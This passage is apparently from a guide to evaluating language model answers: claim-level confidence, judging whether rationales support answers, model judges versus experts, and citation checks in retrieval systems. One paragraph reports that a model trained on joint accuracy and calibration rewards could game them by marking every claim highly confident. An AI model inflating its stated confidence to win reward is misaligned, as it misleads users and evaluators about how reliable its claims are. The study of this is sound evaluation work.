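| Claim-level confidence | 0.006 | 0.208 | 0.623 |

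Claim-level confidence had a far lower ECE but did worse on both of the other measures. It matched the average accuracy very closely but was worse at separating correct from incorrect. The example with five capitals showed this same weakness of ECE, which is a good reason not to choose a method by ECE alone.

The case is weaker for the other models. Abbasli and colleagues report claim-level results for five of the six models, and the method had the lowest ECE on TriviaQA only for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.1 8B, its ECE was 0.200, compared with 0.046 for plain token probability. TriviaQA questions also have short answers, so they aren't a strong test of a method designed for long ones.

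On TruthfulQA, the method's ECE for GPT-4o was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for adjusted token probability. False premises partly explain the higher error. If a user asks why Australia moved its capital from Canberra to Sydney, a model that accepts the premise may give invented reasons with high confidence. Splitting the answer into claims makes each invented reason easier to see but doesn't lower the model's confidence in it. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that questions with false premises need an outside check, such as cross-examination or retrieved evidence.

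They also recommend extracting claims only from a reasoning model's final answer. DeepSeek-R1's long working contained many intermediate claims with poorly calibrated confidence, and averaging them in diluted the score for the final answer. An evaluation of rationale support still needs the rationale's claims, but should keep them separate from the claims in the final answer.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, instead trained a model to state its confidence in each claim. Their method, CURE, has the model reason about the question, list its claims and give each a confidence score. A separate system, VeriScore, checks the claims against retrieved evidence.

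When Liu and Wang rewarded accuracy and calibration together, the model could gain most easily by giving every claim high confidence. They therefore trained for the two in separate stages. In the calibration stage, they showed the model pairs of responses that made the same claims with different confidence scores, and trained it to prefer the response whose scores fitted the evidence.

The accuracy stage then gives each claim a reward of 0.4 if it is correct and −0.6 if not. A claim with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p* − 0.6, so adding it raises the expected total only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. This stage doesn't reward or penalise the confidence numbers, so it doesn't push them upwards.

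Calibration results were mixed. On FactBench, a test of long factual answers, ECE fell from 0.162 for the original model to 0.136, and AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189. AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676, meaning the model's confidence became a slightly worse guide to which claims were false.

CURE can also leave out claims below a chosen confidence and print the confidence scores beside the rest. Removing doubtful claims may improve accuracy, but it can also remove a premise that the committed answer depends on. A judge of rationale support should therefore see the response after any removals, because that is the version the user will read.

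## Judging whether a free-form rationale supports its answer

Support is harder to judge on an open question than on a multiple-choice one, because nobody has listed the other answers that the rationale needs to rule out. A judge who forms only an overall impression can easily miss a gap in the argument. It helps to divide the work into five steps:

1. Record the committed answer exactly as the model gave it, and judge the rationale against that answer alone.
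2. Split the rationale into single statements, as with the claims in a long answer, and keep them in order.
3. Mark the statements that the answer depends on.
4. Check whether each of these is true and, separately, whether it follows from the question or from earlier statements.
5. List the plausible rival answers and ask whether the statements, taken together, are enough to exclude them.

It is important to identify the model's final answer before judging the rationale, because the reasoning may point to a different answer. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had physicians annotate 200 pieces of clinical reasoning about rare diseases and reported a 68.6% mismatch, in which the correct diagnosis appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

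Truth should be recorded in a separate column because a false statement can still support an answer. For example, the false claim that Australia's parliament sits in Sydney supports the answer that Sydney is the capital. The rival answers can come from the repeated responses that an evaluator has already collected to measure agreement. Most of these steps have precedents in published work. The full sequence is a reasoned combination of them, and the check against rival answers is the least tested part.

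### An argument with its deciding step missing

Suppose a model is asked which of the four rocky planets has the hottest surface. It correctly answers "Venus" and gives this rationale:

| Statement | Does the answer depend on it? | True? | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The closer a planet is to the Sun, the more sunlight it receives. | Yes | Yes | Starting fact |
| 2. Mercury and Venus are the two planets closest to the Sun. | Yes | Yes | Starting fact |
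| 3. Venus has one small moon. | No | No | Starting fact |
| 4. Carbon dioxide in an atmosphere traps heat. | Yes | Yes | Starting fact |
| 5. So Venus has the hottest surface. | This is the answer | Yes | No |

The false statement about a moon does no harm, because nothing depends on it. The main problem is that the rationale doesn't rule out Mercury. Statements 1 and 2 count against Earth and Mars, but Mercury is closer to the Sun than Venus, so on these statements alone Mercury would be the better answer. The rationale leaves out that Venus has a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere, and that this warms Venus more than the extra sunlight warms Mercury.

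On a simple scale, a rationale would score 1 if it rules out the rival answers, 0.5 if it favours the answer but doesn't rule out a serious rival, and 0 if it doesn't favour the answer. This rationale scores 0. Mentioning the thick atmosphere would raise the score to 0.5, and adding the comparison with Mercury would raise it to 1.

Many readers would miss the gap because they already know about Venus's atmosphere and supply the fact themselves. A judge model can do the same. The main ways of scoring rationales differ in how well they protect against this:

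| Design | How it works | How it handles the Venus rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic rubric | A judge scores the whole rationale on a few criteria, as in CoRA | The judge may fill the gap from its own knowledge |
| Step scores | A judge scores each step and a program combines the scores | The missing step has no score, so it may not lower the total |
| Reference rationale | A judge compares the rationale with an expert's | The gap is easier to see, but the judge may reject a valid argument that differs from the expert's |
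| Proof grading | An expert or a proof checker requires every necessary step | The rationale fails, but few subjects allow this standard |

### Finding the steps that matter

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turned 1,260 reasoning traces from five models into diagrams that link each step to the earlier steps it draws on. For the mathematics and science questions, a judge then decided whether each step was correct, seeing only the earlier steps linked to it.

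In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% to a correct one. A count of all the errors in a long working would therefore consist mostly of errors that didn't affect the answer. Similarly, in the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, many false steps were in side branches or were later corrected by the model.

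People can mark these links consistently. Pairs of annotators reached an agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, on 31 pieces of reasoning. The exact percentages are uncertain because the automatic version that produced them was much less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.65 for the links. F1 combines the share of real links that the program found with the share of its links that were real.

The links also describe the text, not the model's internal process. Lee and colleagues compared them with a measure of how much hiding one step changed the model's predictions for a later one. That measure was hardly better at identifying the links than choosing the nearest earlier steps. Marking which steps depend on which can help assess whether a rationale supports its answer, but it doesn't show that the rationale is faithful to how the model reached that answer.

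Long rationales are hard to check in practice. The model QwQ averaged 456 steps per problem on a mathematics competition. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that a single strong judge is adequate for short outputs but fails on long reasoning, and proposes using a panel of different models instead. A short written explanation is much easier to check, and a person can mark by hand which steps depend on which.

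### Flawed steps behind correct answers

A simple way to judge a rationale is to average the scores of its steps. Laksh Advani used this method in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers. Three judge models scored each step of the 10,734 traces as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong. A trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8.

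The tasks were ARC, the multiple-choice science test, GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one place. These are the shares of correct answers with flawed reasoning:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
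| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% | 67.9% |
| All three tasks | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% | 58.2% |

On average, the share of flawed rationales was higher on the two free-form tasks than on ARC, although Mistral did slightly better on GSM8K than on ARC. Removing the answer options therefore does not by itself fix rationales. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the subjects differ too.

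These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. Advani tried values from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms. But the same error counts for less in a longer rationale. If one step is completely wrong and the others have no flaws, a four-step rationale averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step rationale averages 0.80 and passes.

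The Venus rationale would also pass, with an average of 0.80, if the judges scored only whether each statement was true. Deleting the irrelevant sentence about the moon would raise the average to 1, even though the answer would still lack support. Advani acknowledges that an average can miss a failure of the argument as a whole.

The 50% to 69% range also counts false statements along with failures of support, so it is not the share of correct answers that lacked support. In a manual sample of flawed steps, 60% of those produced under ordinary prompting contained wrong calculations or misapplied facts, 25% contained invented information, and only 14% were invalid inferences. In Advani's opening example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12, which is correct only because two errors cancel out. It should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16. Other false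 steps may leave an argument that would support the answer if its statements were true.

The judges were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their agreement on 500 steps was a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The three models often gave the same scores, but they may share the same mistakes, and Advani reports no comparison with human experts. The models under test date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current frontier models.

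A pass-or-fail rule is better than an average score for judging whether a rationale supports its answer. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes such a standard for proofs from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which gives 7 points to a complete argument and 0 if any step the argument depends on lacks a proof. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), models often averaged about 0.88 on university-level proofs in analysis, but the share of their proofs that reached the pass mark of 0.9 was lower. The proofs contained most of the argument but lacked some of the precise logic it needed.

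### Comparing with a reference rationale

In 2024, Dong, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *CLR-Bench*, built an early test that scored answers and rationales together. It has 1,018 questions on computer science and artificial intelligence, some of them open-ended. GPT-4o drafted a reference rationale for each question and experts corrected it. A program automatically accepted model rationales that were very similar to the reference, and experts graded the rest with GPT-4o's help. Each rationale received 0, 0.5 or 1, which then combined with the answer's grade:

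| | Rationale correct | Rationale partly correct | Rationale wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.31% on answers alone and 39.00% on this combined measure. Dong and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence of guessing, but the combined score doesn't isolate guessing, because a score of 0.5 can mean either a correct answer with an incomplete argument or a wrong answer with a correct argument. On fill-in-the-blank questions, GPT-4 Turbo's combined score was higher than its answer score, 51.43% against 50.48%, because wrong answers could still earn marks. Scoring answers and rationales separately avoids this ambiguity.

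A reference rationale can help a judge notice a missing step that the judge would otherwise fill in, but it can also lead the judge to reject a different but valid argument. The study of the Spanish residency exam includes a "different but valid" label for such cases. Similarity of wording is a poor way to judge whether a step is missing or a different argument is valid, since a rationale can closely resemble the reference and still omit its most important fact.

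### Grading whole proofs and medical arguments

Mathematics has the clearest standard for a complete argument. In *IMProofBench* (2025), human graders assess proofs for research-level problems. GPT-5.4 produced a complete solution in an estimated 49% of cases. On the 40 questions that also asked for final answers, it scored 75% on those answers. Across those questions, final-answer scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human grades for the proofs, so a correct final answer is useful but far from conclusive evidence of a good argument.

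A proof checker such as Lean can confirm mechanically that each step follows. But someone first has to translate the rationale into the checker's formal language, and a model doing the translation may repair a faulty step. The checker would then approve an argument that the rationale didn't contain. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests translations with reasoning steps that a model has made small changes to in order to invalidate them. A panel of models judged that 97.8% of the changes, across 12,784 steps, had worked. A similar test would be sensible for anyone who uses formal checking to score rationales.

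Medicine has no such checker, so researchers divide the reasoning into parts and write criteria for each. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten models 365 laboratory reports without telling them the clinical problem. On average, the models earned 0.77 of the available points for identifying the relevant information, but only 0.17 for stating the applicable medical rule and citing a source for it, and 0.16 for their recommendations.

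The same models answered at least 97% of multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines correctly. They could recognise the rules but often didn't state them when a patient's case required it. The score was low partly because rationales had to name a source, and a rationale can support its answer without naming one.

*AI Consilium* (2026) has physicians score three parts of a medical opinion separately (the clinical reasoning, the opinion and the final conclusion), using the same eight criteria for each. Separate scores can reveal a correct diagnosis with a poor argument. Evaluators describe such a case in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), where Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified a rare neurological condition that most of the human participants had missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis.

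Such cases may be uncommon on some tasks. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared diagnosis and reasoning scores across 3,033 combinations of case and model, and never found a difference of three points or more. The study concludes that the models were not relying on superficial pattern matching. However, the grading method may partly explain the close scores, because a high reasoning score required a close match with an expert panel's reasoning, which would be difficult with the wrong diagnosis.

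### Whether judges notice a missing step

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as judges of 1,001 mathematical solutions with correct answers but damaged reasoning. The researchers removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the working with a circular argument. The models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples explaining that such flaws should lower the grade.

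The best judge, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4% of the damaged solutions, while GPT-5 marked down only 51.6%. But every judge gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the answer and the reasoning were wrong, so a test using only those two groups would have made them all look reliable.

Two of the four kinds of damage do not remove support in the sense used here. Shuffled steps still justify the answer once a reader puts them in order, and an invented premise can justify an answer if a reader accepts it. Missing steps and circular arguments test support more directly. Most judges caught the circular arguments, but all did poorly on missing steps.

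For example, one problem describes a 60-mile bicycle trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution correctly says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission but treated it as minor, on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction mentally.

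Four models trained specifically to score reasoning steps had the same weakness. The best judged 67.8% of the damaged solutions correctly, and none detected more than 49% of the missing steps. A step can look valid even when the one that should come before it is missing.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues also asked 195 people to grade a set of easier problems. The participants judged 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly, but were close to chance when the flaw was a missing step. Untrained readers therefore can't be relied on to catch missing steps. Asking explicitly which rival answers remain possible might help, because it directs attention to what the rationale leaves out, but these experiments didn't test that.

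### Swapping the answer

A judge of support should base its score on how the rationale relates to the answer. One way to test this is to replace the answer with a plausible rival, leave the other steps unchanged, and score the rationale again. If the original argument was good, the new score should be much lower.

A fall alone does not show that the judge follows the argument. Sun, Yeo and colleagues took damaged solutions that four open-weight judges had wrongly accepted and added 1 to each final answer. This changed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. The reasoning had the same flaw before and after, so the judges had relied heavily on whether the answer was right.

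The test therefore needs unsupported rationales as well as good ones. If "Mercury" replaces "Venus" in the planet example, a good judge should not score the Venus version higher, because the statements don't favour Venus. A judge that scores Venus at 0.9 and Mercury at 0.1 is probably rewarding the correct answer. When a rationale does support its answer, the score should drop like this after the swap.

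### Hiding the answer

Another test is to hide the answer and see whether someone can recover it from the rationale. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues did this in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), using explanations that people had written for common-sense questions. Participants saw an explanation and the answer options, but not the question. They chose the right answer for 43% of the explanations in the CoS-E dataset and 78% in the ECQA dataset.

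A high recovery rate does not prove that an explanation is good, because the answer can also be recovered from an explanation that merely states it. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand and found that 44.8% gave the answer away without adding any useful background knowledge. For example, the explanation for a question about where to find a cheap book reads "discount shop retail shop", which only rephrases the correct option, "discount store".

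For free-form answers, a fairer version of the test would remove the conclusion and every mention of the answer, including paraphrases such as "the second planet from the Sun" for Venus. The evaluator would then show the question and the remaining steps to one group of models or people, and the question alone to a second group. The difference between the groups' answers would measure how much the rationale contributed.

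Without the second group, the Venus rationale would seem excellent, since many people know the answer anyway, so the test works best on questions that the new solver usually can't answer unaided. This version is a reasoned extension of the 2022 experiment. It should accompany a judge's score instead of replacing it, because a rationale may suggest the right answer without giving good grounds for it.

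### Changing length and style

Longer answers often score higher. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary or detailed responses, scores rose with length for both. The median response from DeepSeek V4 Pro grew from about 500 characters to 1,900. A longer response may contain more of the required points, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean the judge is biased.

An evaluator can isolate the effect of length on a judge's scores by adding text that contributes nothing to the argument. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) includes such text among seven kinds of deliberately flawed mathematical reasoning. The wordy, empty examples were more than four times as long as most of the others, but their average judge score was 0.29, compared with 0.32 for examples with an unsupported jump. That judge did not generally give longer reasoning higher scores, though another judge might.

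Style needs a similar test because it can predict correctness. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,300 short rationales from four models that labelled teachers' remarks in class. A classifier that used only the words in each rationale predicted whether the label was right, with an F1 score of 0.83. Faulty rationales were five times as likely to rely on hedging words such as "might" and "could".

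A judge could therefore do quite well on such a task by rewarding confident prose, without assessing the argument. Rewriting a sound rationale hesitantly and a faulty one confidently would expose this, because the scores should hardly change if the meaning stays the same. The rewriter must be careful with words like "probably", which can change how strong a claim is.

The judge's own explanation is not a reliable safeguard either. In *C2-Faith* (2026), when the judge o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, it often wrote that the step "directly follows". It did better on steps with concrete mathematics it could check than on steps that only sounded plausible.

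### How closely judges agree with experts

Recent studies comparing model judges with experts in mathematics and medicine report widely varying results. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to six Olympiad problems, producing 48 proofs for experts and models to grade from 0 to 7. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares a model's grades for students' proofs with those of teaching assistants. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) collects results from earlier medical studies.

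| What the judge graded | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs, with a reference solution and marking scheme (Ospanov and colleagues) | Below 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Olympiad proofs, with neither (Ospanov and colleagues) | At most 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Clinical reasoning, all criteria (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Applying medical evidence to a patient (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.69 |
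| Complex medical reasoning (*Scoping Review*) | 0.47 to 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| Solution quality in students' proofs (*Teaching Assistants*) | 67% | 87% |

The measures differ, so figures can be compared only within a row. The measure for Olympiad proofs corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Judges did better on average with a reference solution and marking scheme, but some smaller models did worse because they failed to follow the reference solution and made things up. Ospanov and colleagues improved several judges by having them argue for each possible grade before choosing one. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46 to 0.63, still below the experts' level.

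Zhao and colleagues found much higher agreement because their judge made many small decisions about whether a response met a specific criterion. Agreement was weaker than the overall figure on applying evidence, the part closest to judging support, and physicians also agreed with one another less on that part. The researchers tested the judge on only one model's responses and warn against concluding that it grades better than physicians.

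A model that agrees with human judges on one task may not agree with them on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested models as judges on five sets of clinical cases. On one set, Claude agreed with physicians 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 77% of the time. On another, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, and Gemini did so 68% of the time. No unmodified model matched the rate of agreement between physicians on all five sets.

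Similar average scores can also hide disagreement. In *GTBench* (2026), a judge put GPT-5's accuracy on a group of graph-theory problems at 82%, and human experts put it at 81%. But on one topic they disagreed about the main type of error in the models' proofs, possibly because the judge missed subtle mistakes in definitions. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that several smaller or less expensive judges were either too inaccurate or biased towards proofs by particular models.

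### When the experts' grade is itself open to dispute

Some disagreements arise because nobody has specified how much a rationale may leave out. In the teaching study, the model was stricter than the assistants and took off marks for skipping steps that the course allowed students to omit. In the experiment by Sun, Yeo and colleagues, judges were too lenient about missing steps. The instructions should therefore describe the intended reader and what that reader can fill in. A physician may not need an explanation of why a high potassium level is dangerous, but a patient might.

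The grading scale can also create disagreements. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined 45 proofs that judges passed but human graders failed. The humans gave 32 of them a 4 or 5 out of 7, but the judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A judge that considered a proof mostly right had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 counted as a pass. When a stronger model graded 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, it agreed with the original judges on 18.

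*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that lowering the pass mark for proofs from 7 points to 6 changed the measured accuracy of most judges. An evaluator should choose the scale and the pass mark before comparing a judge with experts, and give the judge and the experts the same scale.

*AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. For rationale support, at least two experts should independently grade the same sample, which should include correct answers with a missing step and wrong answers with good arguments. If the experts can't agree on whether a gap matters, there is no firm standard for checking the judge's score on that rationale. Tu and colleagues raise a related concern that if a question is too hard for the judge to tell whether an answer is correct, the judge may not be able to assess the reasoning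 either. The expert sample should therefore include questions as difficult as the hardest ones in the evaluation.

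## Checking a rationale against retrieved evidence

When a model answers from retrieved documents, an evaluator can compare each claim in the rationale with the text it cites, instead of relying on a judge's own knowledge. The comparison involves four separate questions:

1. Sufficiency: did retrieval return enough to answer the question?
2. Entailment: do the cited passages entail each claim?
3. Justification: do the claims together justify the committed answer?
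4. Source quality: are the sources reliable and current?

Researchers have tested methods for checking sufficiency and entailment. Checking justification requires the same methods as checking any free-form rationale, and assessing source quality still depends largely on human judgement. The four-part sequence combines these checks on the basis of reasoning, and none of the studies below tested it as a whole. The sequence also can't show whether the model used the passages it cites.

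### How each check can fail

Suppose a customer asks a shop's RAG system whether the warranty on a K2 kettle covers limescale damage, and the system answers "Yes". The kettle and its documents are invented, but any of these failures could lie behind such an answer:

| Check | What went wrong | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The system retrieved the user manual and a price list, but not the warranty terms. | Better search, or declining to answer |
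| Entailment | The rationale claims that the warranty covers limescale, but the cited page never mentions it. | Citing a page that does, or dropping the claim |
| Justification | The cited page shows that the warranty lasts two years, and the rationale concludes from this alone that it covers limescale. | Better reasoning |
| Source quality | The cited page does cover limescale, but the manufacturer replaced those terms last year. | Removing or dating old pages |

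A low overall score would not show which of the four cases occurred, though each requires a developer to repair a different part of the system. One failure can also cause another. For example, a model that never received the warranty terms may invent them and cite the manual. It therefore makes sense to go through the checks in order and begin repairs at the first one that fails.

An average can also hide a very low score. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. They scored whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim it was cited for. When GPT-5.4 could make up to 150 tool calls, it scored 99.2% on each of the first two measures and 16.7% on the third, for an average of 72%.

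### Whether the evidence is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency without requiring a reference answer. Retrieved text *C* is sufficient for a question *Q* if some answer *A′* is plausible given the information in *C*. Unlike entailment, sufficiency doesn't concern one particular answer, so a page that excludes limescale from the kettle's warranty is sufficient even though it contradicts the system's "Yes".

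The definition allows answers that combine several facts, as long as the text states how those facts connect. If the text states only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is not sufficient for answering where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also states that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

To test automatic methods, Joren and colleagues labelled by hand whether the text in each of 115 question-text pairs was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of the labels. An entailment model given the correct answer matched 83%, and searching the text for the correct answer matched 81%. A smaller model, FLAMe, matched 88%, but long texts had to be split into pieces for it, and a text counted as sufficient if any single piece was. This method can miss sufficient texts whose relevant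 facts are spread over two pieces.

Insufficient evidence is common even in standard tests. Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, comes with its own passages, but Gemini judged them insufficient for 55% of the sampled questions. The models under test, all from 2024, still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the evidence was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were to yes-or-no questions, where a guess has a 50% chance of being right, and for others the model filled a gap from memory. A correct answer is therefore only a weak sign that retrieval worked, and an evaluator should record separately whether the evidence was sufficient.

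### Citation recall and precision

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual test of whether a passage supports a claim, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Under AIS, a claim *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

Someone first has to expand a claim such as "He was 25 years old" to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". A source that gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the expanded claim, although the reader has to do the subtraction. The two dates can come from different passages, because *P* can consist of several.

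Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this idea into two automatic scores in a benchmark called ALCE. Let $C_i$ be the passages cited for statement $s_i$, and let φ be an entailment model that returns 1 if a text entails a statement and 0 if not. *Citation recall* for the statement is:

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i),\, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

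"Concat" joins all the cited passages into one text before the test. The score for a response is the average over its statements.

*Citation precision* penalises citations that add nothing. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it doesn't entail the statement by itself and the other citations entail it without *c*:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}),\, s_i) = 1$$

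A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The precision of a response is the average score of its citations.

Suppose the statement "The K2 has a two-year warranty" cites three passages:

- Passage A: "The K2 belongs to the Home range."
- Passage B: "Every Home product carries a two-year warranty."
- Passage C: "The K2 comes in red and black."

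If a statement cites passages A, B and C, and together they entail it, recall is 1. Neither A nor B is enough alone, but if either is removed, the remaining passages no longer entail the statement, so both score 1 for precision. Removing C changes nothing, so C scores 0, and precision is 2/3. A checker that tested each passage separately would wrongly reject the statement.

ALCE's scores matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the precision rule overlooks partial support. A passage that supports half of a sentence counts as irrelevant if the other citations cover the whole sentence. Other researchers define "recall" and "precision" with slightly different rules, so a published score needs to be reported with its definition.

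A response can have good citations and still not be useful. For example, a response that copies the top retrieved passage and cites it gets nearly perfect citation scores, whether or not the passage answers the question.

### Checking against the original text

RAG systems often shorten documents before the model reads them. An evaluator who checks claims against the shortened text can miss errors that the shortening introduced. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured citation precision against both the shortened and original text on 944 factual questions. With one summarising method, precision was 0.86 against the summaries and 0.12 against the original passages.

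The lower figure is uncertain. An automatic search looked for the original passage behind each summary and accepted only snippets that entailed the summary on their own, so it could miss a summary that combined two sources. The same entailment model selected the passages and scored the citations, and no human checked the results. Even so, the evaluator should keep the original text and link each summary to it.

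### Four claims out of five

Suppose the kettle system answers "Yes, the warranty covers limescale damage" and gives five claims, each with a citation:

| Claim | Do the cited pages entail it? | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The K2 has a two-year warranty. | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The warranty covers manufacturing faults. | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Limescale can build up on the heating element. | Yes | No |
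| 4. Owners should descale the kettle every month. | Yes | No |
| 5. Limescale damage counts as a manufacturing fault. | No | Yes |

The sources support four of the five claims, so the support score is 4/5 = 0.8. But the answer depends on claim 5, the unsupported one. No other claim connects limescale to the warranty, and claim 4 even suggests that preventing limescale is the owner's job.

If claim 4 had been the unsupported one, the score would also be 0.8, but the answer would still be supported. Irrelevant claims can also inflate the score. Five more supported claims about the kettle's colour and capacity would raise it to 0.9 without adding any support for the answer.

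A judge who saw only the rationale could fairly give it a high score for support, because the five claims would justify the answer if they were all true. The evaluator should therefore judge justification twice, first with all the claims and then with only those that the sources entail. This rationale passes the first check and fails the second. Checking twice is a reasoned extension of the methods for free-form rationales, and the evaluator can report the share of supported claims separately.

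### Unreliable, outdated and conflicting sources

A retrieved page can entail a false claim if the page itself is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality outside AIS and assume that something else will measure it. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, text can also be sufficient when the answer it contains is wrong. An evaluator therefore has to check separately who published the page, when, and whether a newer version has replaced it. Several pages that copy one original should count as one source.

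A claim such as "The current warranty covers limescale" can be true one year and false the next, so the evaluator should record when the user asked and which version of the page the system retrieved.

A citation check can easily miss conflicts between retrieved passages because it covers only the passages the model cited. Suppose retrieval returns an old warranty that covers limescale and a new one that excludes it. A rationale that cites only the old warranty can pass the entailment check on every claim. To find the conflict, the evaluator must compare the claims the answer depends on with all the retrieved passages, including the uncited ones.

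Joren and colleagues classify contradictory text as insufficient. That is reasonable when nothing in the text resolves the contradiction, but the same label then covers searches that found nothing and searches that found two incompatible answers. Conflicting text should have its own label so that developers can tell these cases apart. If the pages are dated, a good rationale could mention both answers and explain why the newer one applies.

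Word matching alone can't detect that a passage contradicts a claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that supporting and contradicting passages shared almost the same amount of vocabulary with a claim. A model trained to check citations gave the supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and the contradicting ones 0.50. A scorer that returns only a degree of support also can't distinguish a passage that contradicts the claim from one that doesn't address it. An entailment model with a separate "contradicts" label can at least try to make that distinction.

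### Testing the scorers

Checking thousands of citations requires an automatic scorer. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested whether a scorer that works on one dataset also works on others. They compared eight:

- *Word overlap* counts the words that the claim and the evidence share.
- *MiniLM* and *MPNet* turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how close the two lists are.
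- A fixed *blend* combines word overlap with MiniLM.
- *BERTScore* makes a similar comparison of meaning, but token by token.
- Two *entailment models* estimate whether the evidence entails the claim. One learned from general sentence pairs, and the other's training also included FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.
- *MiniCheck* is a model built specifically to check claims against documents.

The main test used 1,610 human-labelled examples from four datasets. AttributedQA has short claims, LFQA has long answers with long evidence, and Stanford-GenSearch and ExpertQA contain other answers with citations. Ding and colleagues also tested on two outside datasets. HAGRID has 2,150 examples from long answers that quote short pieces of evidence, and VitaminC has 4,000 short factual claims.

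They measured each scorer by AUROC, which here is the chance that a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one. Suppose three supported claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsupported claims score 0.6 and 0.2. The supported claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID | VitaminC |
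|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
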